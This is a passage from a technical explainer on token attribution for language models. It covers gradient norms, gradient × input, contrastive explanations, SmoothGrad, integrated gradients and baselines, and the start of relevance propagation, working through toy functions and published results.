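# Gradient-based and inference-based token attribution for language model classification and generation

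## What a token attribution explains

A token attribution gives each token, or piece of text, in a language model's input a number that estimates how much it mattered to an output. If a model labels a film review as negative, an attribution might put 0.6 on "waste", 0.1 on "time" and almost nothing on "the". Researchers usually show the numbers as a heatmap, with each word shaded by its score, and call the result a saliency map, input attribution, feature importance or highlight explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the estimated importance of input token $x_i$ to the prediction. Developers use these scores in debugging to find out why a model produced a particular word or whether it relies on a demographic detail it should ignore.

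Most attribution methods fall into two families. Gradient-based methods take derivatives inside the model. Inference-based methods, more often called perturbation-based, run the model on altered inputs and compare the outputs. Much of the early work concerned text classifiers, and researchers have since adapted both families to models that generate text.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, a vector of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the token at the input. Everything after that is arithmetic on these vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) traces the arithmetic through a transformer, the network design behind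 most current language models. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, and part of what it adds comes from other positions through attention, which takes a weighted sum over them. By the last layer, the vector that started as the embedding of "able" can carry information about much of the text before it.

The model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix and gets a logit for every token in the vocabulary, an unbounded score for that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

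$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logarithm of $p_i$ is the token's log-probability. It is zero for a token that is certain to come next and falls further below zero as the token becomes less likely.

If a vocabulary has two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, shifting every logit by the same amount has no effect on the output, so only the differences between logits affect the prediction. An attribution method that explains one raw logit can therefore report a large effect for a word that raised every logit equally and left the prediction unchanged.

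GPT-type models learn by next-token prediction, in which training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually follows in a text. To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

### A class, a label word or a text

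People get decisions from language models in three ways. The oldest is a classification head, a small output layer trained on top of the network. It has one output per class, so its answer is always one of those classes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives BERT as the typical model for this work. BERT reads a text and represents it, while GPT-type models generate text. In the classifiers in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), the head computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$, where $h$ is a vector that summarises the text, $\theta$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a prediction.

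A generative model can do the same job without a new layer. The user puts the review into a prompt that ends with "Sentiment:" and compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token. This is label-word classification, and it differs from a classification head in three ways that affect the scores. First, the probability is spread over the entire vocabulary. A model might give "Positive" a probability of 0.40 and "Negative" 0.02, with the remaining 0.58 going to tokens such as "positive" in lower case. The raw probability of 0.40 suggests uncertainty, even though the model clearly favours "Positive" over "Negative" (by 3 logits, or 95% to 5%). Second, the user has to choose the label words. "Good" and "Positive" are different tokens with different logits, and a label that splits into several tokens needs a rule for combining them. Third, the instructions are part of the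 input, so they receive attribution scores alongside the review, and the user has to decide whether to count them.

Free text is the hardest case because there is no single output to explain. If someone asks the model why the film failed and gets three sentences back, each token in those sentences came from its own distribution and then became part of the input for the next. Grad-ELLM, a method from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), computes scores for the next-token logit at every step and then aggregates them over the steps. One can also explain the sequence log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens.

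### The target score

In all three settings, gradient-based and inference-based attribution methods both need a single number, the target score $f(x)$ for an input $x$. Ferrando and colleagues give logits and probabilities as the usual choices. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines both a gradient method and a masking method relative to a chosen target quantity, such as the log-probability of a generated token.

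An attribution explains only the target score. Suppose that deleting the word "Sentiment" from the prompt above lowers the logits of "Positive" and "Negative" by 4 each. The word then has a large effect if the target score is the logit of "Positive", but no effect if it is the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". Both results are correct, because the word indicates that a label should come next but not which one. A developer who wants to know why the model called the review positive rather than negative should use the difference as the target score, because a heatmap for the single logit would be misleading.

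How important a word appears also depends on whether its effect is measured in logits or probability. If the model prefers "Positive" to "Negative" by 6 logits and those are the only two options, the probability of "Positive" is 0.998. Removing a word that contributes 2 logits lowers the probability to 0.982. That word supplied a third of the preference in logits, but a reader who saw only the change in probability, less than 0.02, could easily dismiss it.

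Other targets are possible. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers separate gradient-based attributions for a specific logit, for the model's full predictive distribution and for its uncertainty. A word could plausibly matter for one of these and hardly at all for another, so we can only say which words mattered once we have specified the target.

### Gradients, altered inputs and attention weights

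The gradient of the target score $f$ with respect to a token's embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope is the rate at which $f$ would change if that number moved a little. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. Because this function is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere. A language model is very far from linear, so its slopes describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input. They are attractive because one forward pass and one backward pass give the slopes for every token at once. The method then has to reduce each token's thousands of slopes to a single score. More elaborate versions average the gradient over several inputs or change the rules of the backward pass.

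Inference-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes token $i$, runs the model again, and scores the token as $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the input without that token. If deleting "moving" from the review lowers the preference for "Positive" from 6 logits to 4, "moving" scores 2. Variants blank the word out, replace it with a plausible alternative, or alter many words at once and fit a simple model to the results. These methods don't need access to the model's internals, but every altered input requires another run. The scores can also be hard to interpret. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that the probability may drop because the altered sentence is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because an important word is missing.

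Attention weights are a third, disputed source of per-token scores. The model already computes them, and they look like an attribution. Jain and Wallace tested them on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that transformers have largely replaced. On one negative film review, the attention fell on "waste". They substituted weights that fell on "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Across their datasets, the average rank correlation between attention and gradient scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but rejected the test with substituted weights, because it separated the weights from the trained component that produces them. They argued that attention provides an explanation, and that the existence of others does not refute it. When they trained whole models to attend elsewhere,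 the alternative weights were less extreme, and on three of four datasets they guided a simpler classifier much less well than the original weights did. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. For the narrower task of scoring input tokens, Bastings and Filippova have the stronger argument. They point out that an attention weight describes one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other tokens, while other attribution methods typically cover the whole path from embedding to target score. Attention scores are now used mainly as a comparison. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, lists them as a separate family in its tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

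### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can convince people and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

Some film reviewers write their rating into the text, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) cites a finding that BERT sentiment classifiers learn to largely ignore the rest of the review when a pattern like "7 / 10" is present. If such a classifier is given the review "A moving story with brilliant performances, 7 / 10", a heatmap with its darkest shading on "moving" and "brilliant" is wrong, even though it looks right because a person would point to those words. Putting all the weight on "7 / 10" would be much closer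 to the truth, though it would look like a malfunction.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks sensible therefore does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people knew what the model had used, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the scores with words that human annotators have marked has the same problem, since the marks record what a person would rely on. Even a demonstrated benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking heatmaps accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection to the model's reasoning. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters when, for example, a judge reads an explanation of a model's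 prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst one the judge could get.

Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process and check a heatmap against it, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Two examples are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how the output changes when they remove the highly scored words or keep only those. Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, because any explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input, which seems a sensible standard. A practical difficulty remains because methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* shows four common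 methods producing visibly different heatmaps for the same sentence and BERT model.

### Three toy functions

When heatmaps for a real model conflict, it is hard to tell which to believe. This is easier to judge for very small functions, because their whole behaviour fits in a table. Let $a$ and $b$ stand for two words, each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the function's value be the target score.

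| $a$ | $b$ | $A = \min(1, a+b)$ | $B = a \cdot b$ | $C = a \cdot b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Function A represents redundant evidence. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either word alone is enough to determine the classification. Neither word is necessary when the other is present, so it is not obvious how to divide the credit between them.

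In function B, two words count as evidence only when they appear together. For example, "not bad" is mild praise, though neither "not" nor "bad" is praise by itself. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes list such pairs among the cases where attribution can fail. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind the use of heatmaps, that the parts of an input contribute independently, and both A and B violate it. In each function, the effect of adding one word depends on whether the other is already there, so no fixed pair of numbers, one per word, can be added to reproduce the column in the table.

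The columns for B and C are identical because $b^2 = b$ when $b$ is 0 or 1, so no experiment that only inserts and deletes words can tell the two functions apart. They differ when $b$ is between 0 and 1. For example, at $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, B is 0.5 and C is 0.25. No text contains half a word, but an embedding is a list of continuous numbers, so a computer can evaluate the model just as easily halfway between a word's embedding and a vector of zeros.

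## Scores from a single gradient

The gradient-based scores that take the least compute need one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. In the forward pass, the model computes its logits from the text, and the software stores the intermediate values from every layer. The backward pass starts from the target score $f$ and applies the chain rule layer by layer, multiplying the derivatives of successive steps, until it reaches the embeddings. It stops there because tokens are discrete entries in a list, so $f$ has no derivative with respect to them.

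Every token now has a gradient vector $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$, where $x_i$ is the token's embedding. An input of 200 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding has 819,200 slopes. The same calculation works for generated text. *LLM Attribution Classes*, from the documentation of the Captum software library, describes a tool that takes gradients of the log-probability of each generated token and of the whole response.

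### One number per token

Three formulas are common for reducing a token's slopes to a single score:

$$\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_k |g_{i,k}| \qquad \|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{i,k}^2} \qquad g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_k g_{i,k}\,x_{i,k}$$

The L1 and L2 gradient norms measure the size of the gradient vector. The third formula, gradient × input, is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. For a toy embedding $(2, 1, 0.5)$ with gradient $(0.5, -2, 1)$, the L1 norm is 3.5 and the L2 norm is about 2.3, so the target score is fairly sensitive to this token. Gradient × input gives $1 - 2 + 0.5 = -0.5$, a small score against the target.

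A norm discards the sign of every slope and can't be negative, so "brilliant" and "dreadful" could get the same dark shading in a heatmap for "Positive". Keeping the signs would not be enough, since each slope only gives the effect of raising one number in the embedding, which may move the embedding towards the word or away from it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in images, where the gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, though both are evidence for a ball. The dot product accounts for this by using the direction from zero to the token's actual embedding.

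The choice also matters when a user adds up scores over a passage. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient method for long documents that sums the L1 norms of all the tokens in each passage. Norms never cancel, so a long passage tends to get a higher total than a short one even if most of its words are irrelevant. With gradient × input, positive and negative scores cancel, so a passage full of strong but conflicting evidence can score near zero.

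### An estimate of blanking the token out

Gradient × input has a more precise meaning than "slope times size". A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a flat surface around the actual input, so that for a nearby input $x'$

$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \sum_j g_j \cdot (x'_j - x_j)$$

Now set the embedding of token $i$ to zero and leave the others alone. Only one term of the sum survives, and rearranging gives

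$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to 0}) \approx g_i \cdot x_i$$

The left-hand side is a leave-one-out score that replaces the token with zeros. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) accordingly describes gradient methods as approximations of erasing a token and measuring the change.

The estimate is exact if the model is linear in that embedding. Otherwise it has an error, whose leading part depends on the curvature of $f$:

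$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to 0}) \approx g_i \cdot x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_i^{\top} H_i\, x_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives for token $i$, which records how the slopes change. Taylor estimates are less reliable for large steps, such as moving an embedding to zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) therefore adds second-derivative information to its scores, and argues that first-order gradients can underestimate or entirely miss a token's influence in decoder-only models (the GPT type).

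Setting a token's embedding to zero is a slightly odd experiment, even if its effect is estimated perfectly. The zero vector is not normally the embedding of any word, and deleting the token from the text would also move every later token one place forward. So it is perhaps not surprising that gradient × input, though better motivated than the norms, isn't always more faithful. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured better faithfulness for both norms than for gradient × input on a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned for sentiment.

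### Saturation and double counting

The three toy functions show how the estimate behaves when both words are present. Each "embedding" is a single number equal to 1, so gradient × input equals the slope at $(1,1)$.

| Function | Output | Gradient × input for $a$, $b$ | Sum of scores | Effect of zeroing $a$ alone, $b$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = \min(1, a+b)$ | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| $B = a \cdot b$ | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 |
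| $C = a \cdot b^2$ | 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 1 |

In A, the sum $a+b$ is 2 and the function stops rising at 1, so small changes to either word don't affect the output and both slopes are zero. This is saturation, where a feature has a large overall effect but a small derivative at the actual input. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", the heatmap could be blank at both words even though they determined the classification.

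The Taylor estimate for A is correct, since blanking out either word alone leaves the output at 1. But removing one word at a time can't reveal redundant evidence. Saturation can also make the estimate wrong. For a single word with $f = \min(1, 3a)$, the slope at $a = 1$ is zero, so the estimate is zero, but removing the word takes the output from 1 to 0.

Real models saturate when they are confident. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to avoid plain gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and uses integrated gradients, which average the slopes along a path from a baseline input. Some of the saturation comes from the choice of target score. When the model prefers "Positive" by 6 logits, as in the earlier example, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to that preference is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.0025, so every score is roughly 400 times smaller than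 with the logit difference as the target. The log-probability has the same problem, because its slope is $1-p$. Words within one review keep the same ranking, but a user who compares raw scores across reviews would conclude that words matter least where the model is most certain. Using the logit difference removes this factor, but not the saturation in the layers below.

Function B has the opposite fault. Both words are necessary, so "not" and "bad" each get full credit, and their scores add up to 2 for an output of 1. Gradient × input scores are separate estimates that don't have to add up to the output, so these scores don't mean that each word supplied half of the praise, or that together they supplied twice the model's output.

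In C, $b$ gets a score of 2, although blanking it out changes the output by only 1. The curvature term accounts for the difference. The second derivative with respect to $b$ is 2, and subtracting half of it from the score gives the actual change, $2 - 1 = 1$. The extra 1 in the score is awkward because it reflects only what C does at values of $b$ such as 0.9 and 1.1, and C gives the same output as B on actual texts.

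### Why this token and not another

A language model's next token has to satisfy many requirements at once, and the gradient of its logit mixes the evidence for all of them. Yin and Neubig give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Plain gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, in this case "from". That word explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

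Their remedy is contrastive attribution, which explains the preference for the chosen token $y_t$ over a named alternative $y_f$, called the foil:

$$g_i^{*} = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out. With "walking" it is "stop". The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so contrastive gradient × input equals the score for "barking" minus the score for the foil. Norms don't subtract in this way, and the user has to subtract the gradient vectors before taking the norm.

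To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to pick out such words automatically, sorted the input tokens by score and took the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct word, so that an average of 1 means the method always put a correct word on top. These are some of the results for gradient × input on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters):

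| What has to agree | Average distance to the evidence, in tokens | Plain | Contrastive | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teenagers" and "themselves" | 2.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| "this" and "mouse" | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| "those" and "guys", with an adjective between | 2.05 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Plain gradient × input looks excellent in the second row but does worse than random in the other two, probably because it favours the preceding word whatever the question. That word is the right answer when the evidence is adjacent. In the full results, contrast lowered the score in only four of the eleven tests, the four in which the evidence was on average little more than one token away.

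Yin and Neubig report that contrastive scores align better on average across methods, models and measures, but the advantage is less secure than this average suggests. On GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), contrast lowered the rank score of gradient × input in eight of the eleven tests, and the mean rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. A method also scores well on the benchmark by finding the word that a grammarian would point to, so the benchmark is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

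The user study in "Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The improvement is small, and when GPT-2's prediction was wrong, the students were right only 52.3% of the time even with contrastive heatmaps, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

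More recently, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrast to debug larger tasks in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They explained the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct one, using a modified backward pass instead of the plain gradient. In one case, they told Qwen3-0.6B not to use any commas, and it wrote one after its opening phrase. When they compared the comma with "and", the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. It clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter version but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which suggests the small model gave the instruction too little weight.

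The main difficulty was finding a suitable alternative. Tan and colleagues required that swapping it in put the answer back on a correct path, and only 17.0% of failures on agent tasks and 40.7% on maths problems yielded a usable pair. The exact choice may matter less than this requirement implies. In a sample of 12 failures, other plausible alternatives shared about 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens with the original. Many of the maths errors remained unexplained even with a good pair. For example, when the model got a digit of $1.0175^{20}$ wrong, knowing which input tokens favoured the wrong digit did not show where the calculation had failed.

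### Noise and averaging

Gradients can also change abruptly between almost identical inputs. Smilkov and colleagues varied an image along a line so short that the images at its two ends looked the same to a person. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed greatly. If this is typical, the gradient at any one input depends partly on tiny, arbitrary details of that input.

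Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that the heatmaps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the results were judged by eye. The paper also raises the possibility that scattered, noisy-looking maps describe the network accurately and smoothing only makes them nicer to look at.

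SmoothGrad may not carry over well to text, because adding noise to an embedding generally produces a vector that matches no word, whereas a slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph. Averaging also doesn't fix the underlying method's other faults. In function A, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on each word almost never brings $a+b$ below 1, so the average slopes are still zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) makes the general point that SmoothGrad inherits the sensitivities of whatever method it averages, including gradient × input's dependence on how the inputs are represented.

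Noise seems to be a problem in current decoder-only models. Wang and colleagues blame it for the weak results of gradients on long documents, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* warns that it can accumulate over the steps of a generated answer. There is little evidence that SmoothGrad fixes the problem in these models. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to language models, but it averages integrated gradients, so its results don't show how smoothing affects a plain gradient. Using fifty noisy copies also requires fifty forward and backward passes, which removes the main advantage of a single gradient, that it needs only one of each.

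## Integrated gradients and backward passes adapted to transformers

Like SmoothGrad, integrated gradients averages the gradient over several inputs, but these are much further from the actual input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, representing missing information, to the actual input. Other methods use a single backward pass but change its rules, mainly in the parts of a transformer where ordinary gradients give misleading totals.

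### Averaging slopes along a path

Let $x'$ be the baseline, for example a row of all-zero embeddings as long as the text. The score for number $k$ in the embedding of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,k} = (x_{i,k} - x'_{i,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every embedding is halfway between the two. The integral is the average slope along this path, and the factor in front is the change in the number from baseline to input. A token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding. If the slopes were the same everywhere and the baseline were zero, the result would be gradient × input.

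Unlike gradient × input, these scores have a fixed total:

$$\sum_{i,k} \mathrm{IG}_{i,k} = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness. In a tiny step along the path, each number in the embeddings moves a little, and the slope of $f$ with respect to that number times its movement is its share of the change in $f$. The shares add up to the whole change for that step, and the changes for all the steps add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The formula adds up each number's shares over all the steps, so the resulting attributions have the same total.

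In the toy functions, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, the values of both words rise together, so $a = b = \alpha$. In A, both slopes are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where $a+b$ reaches 1, and 0 after that, so each word gets 1/2. In B, each word's slope is the other word's value, $\alpha$, which averages 1/2. In C, the slope for $a$ is $b^2 = \alpha^2$, which averages 1/3, and the slope for $b$ is $2ab = 2\alpha^2$, which averages 2/3.

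| Function | Gradient × input for $a$, $b$ | Integrated gradients for $a$, $b$ | Total of the integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A = \min(1, a+b)$ | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| $B = a \cdot b$ | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| $C = a \cdot b^2$ | 1, 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1 |

This fixes both faults of the single gradient. The redundant words in A now share the credit, and the scores in B no longer add up to twice the output. But the words in both examples score 1/2 each, so a user can't tell from the scores whether either word is enough, as in A, or both are necessary, as in B.

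The scores for C are harder to defend. B and C give the same output for every combination of present and absent words, yet $b$ gets 1/2 in B and 2/3 in C. The difference comes entirely from points such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, where B is 0.25 and C is 0.125. In a language model, these points are blends of a word's embedding with the baseline, and no text produces them. Training does not include such blends either, so the model's behaviour there is largely accidental, but it still affects the integrated gradients scores.

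Integrated gradients can still reveal useful information about a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a small network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. It gave high scores to "how many" for numerical answers, as a person would expect, but it also showed that "charles" pushed the network towards a yes/no answer. A developer could easily check this by changing the name.

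### Why a straight line

Completeness holds on every path from the baseline to the input, but the attributions can differ between paths. If the path for function B raises $a$ from 0 to 1 before raising $b$, the output doesn't change while $a$ rises because $b$ is still 0, so $b$ receives all the attribution. Reversing the order gives it all to $a$.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line by setting out axioms that an attribution method should satisfy. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this test whenever the model is flat at the input. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. They prove that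 the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

That result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the scores come from a single path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, makes this point about uniqueness proofs in general. Averaging over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients from zero gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, while averaging over both orders of insertion gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. For C, averaging over the two orders gives 1/2 and 1/2, the same as for B, because the result depends only on the function's values when each word is fully present or fully absent.

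### The choice of baseline

Completeness requires the attribution scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the quantity being explained. Suppose the logit margin in favor of "Positive" is 6 for a review, 1 for a sequence of zero embeddings and −1 for a sequence of filler tokens. The scores then add up to 5 with the zero baseline and 7 with the filler baseline, and both totals are correct.

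Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero. For text they use zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. The near-zero condition needs adapting for language models. If the target score is a logit difference, the condition means that the baseline favours neither option. It makes no sense for a log-probability, because a value of zero means that the model is certain of the token.

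Some users prefer a baseline made of real tokens, such as the padding token that software adds to make texts in a batch equally long. The model normally ignores padding, so its embedding may have had little or no training, in which case a row of padding is hardly more natural than a row of zeros. Many GPT-type models have no padding token, so users often substitute the end-of-sequence token. That token has a trained embedding, but it carries information because it marks the end of a document. Any token that is the same in the baseline and the input scores exactly zero, because its embedding does not change between the two. In their translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers, so those two markers could not receive any attribution.

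*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because someone has to choose the baseline and the number of steps, and in ordinary use there is no correct answer to tune them against. This is a fair objection. A practical response is to compute the scores with two or three reasonable baselines and trust only the features of the heatmap that appear with all of them.

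### The number of steps and the completeness gap

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a language model, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,k} \approx (x_{i,k} - x'_{i,k}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{j}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

By completeness, if the scores don't add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the sum is too coarse. For function B with 20 steps, each word gets 0.525 and the total is 1.05, a completeness gap of 5%. Evaluating each interval at its midpoint instead of its far end gives B's exact scores even with a single step, though C would still need more.

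Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5%, and advised developers to check it and increase $m$ if necessary. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear. Recent comparisons sometimes use far fewer. Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* used 16 steps for integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, as a compromise between stability and memory. A poor result with so few steps could come from the approximation rather than the method.

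Integrated gradients are probably especially hard to approximate in transformers when the baseline is zero. Llama models rescale each vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, so shrinking every embedding to a tenth of its length barely changes what that layer receives. Much of the change in the output may therefore happen very close to the baseline, where evenly spaced steps put few points.

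A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but doesn't guarantee them, because errors for different tokens can cancel in the total. Completeness also holds for every baseline and every path, so even a gap of zero isn't evidence that the baseline was sensible.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* argues that integrated gradients can miss influence. Its example is a function that equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. With the input $(0,0)$ and the baseline $(-1,-1)$, the function is flat along the entire path, so both scores are zero, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would change the output. The example is less damaging than it looks, because integrated gradients explains the change in output between the input and the baseline, and here the output is 0 at both. Measuring the effect of raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would require a different baseline.

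### Random baselines and one word at a time

GradientSHAP uses a set of baselines instead of a single one. It repeatedly draws a baseline at random from the set, picks a random point on the line between it and the input, and multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline. The score is the average of these products. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) extends completeness to random baselines, so that the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. With a limited number of draws, this holds only approximately.

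Averaging over baselines can shrink the scores. For function A, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives scores of 1/2 and 1/2, while $(1,0)$ gives zeros because the output is 1 at both ends of the path. The averaged scores are 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to the output minus the average baseline output, $1 - 0.5$. The scores also shrink when the baselines are real reviews and many of them already contain strong evidence for the same class, because the scores then measure how the input differs from a typical review.

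Sequential integrated gradients (Enguehard, 2023) addresses the unnatural blends instead. It moves one word at a time from its baseline to its actual embedding while the other words keep their actual embeddings, so each point on the path contains only one artificial embedding. A language model is more likely to behave normally on such an input than on a sentence in which every word is blended with its baseline.

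On the toy functions, sequential integrated gradients gives scores of 0 and 0 for A, and 1 and 1 for both B and C. These are the effects of zeroing each word alone. Because each path changes only one word, completeness implies that the attributions across that word's embedding sum to the output with the word minus the output with its baseline in its place. Apart from any later rescaling, the token's score is therefore a leave-one-out score, which two forward passes would give without any gradients. The method no longer separates B from C, which is an improvement, but it again fails to detect redundant evidence.

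### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pursues a fixed total without a path. It starts with the target logit at the output and passes that amount backwards through the network, dividing it up at each layer. Arras and colleagues state the conservation rule as

$$\sum_t R_t^l = f(x) \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

where $f(x)$ is the target logit, $R_t^l$ is the relevance of token position $t$ at layer $l$, and $R_t^0$ is the score of the input token.

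In a linear layer, each output neuron is a weighted sum, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The standard rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of that sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

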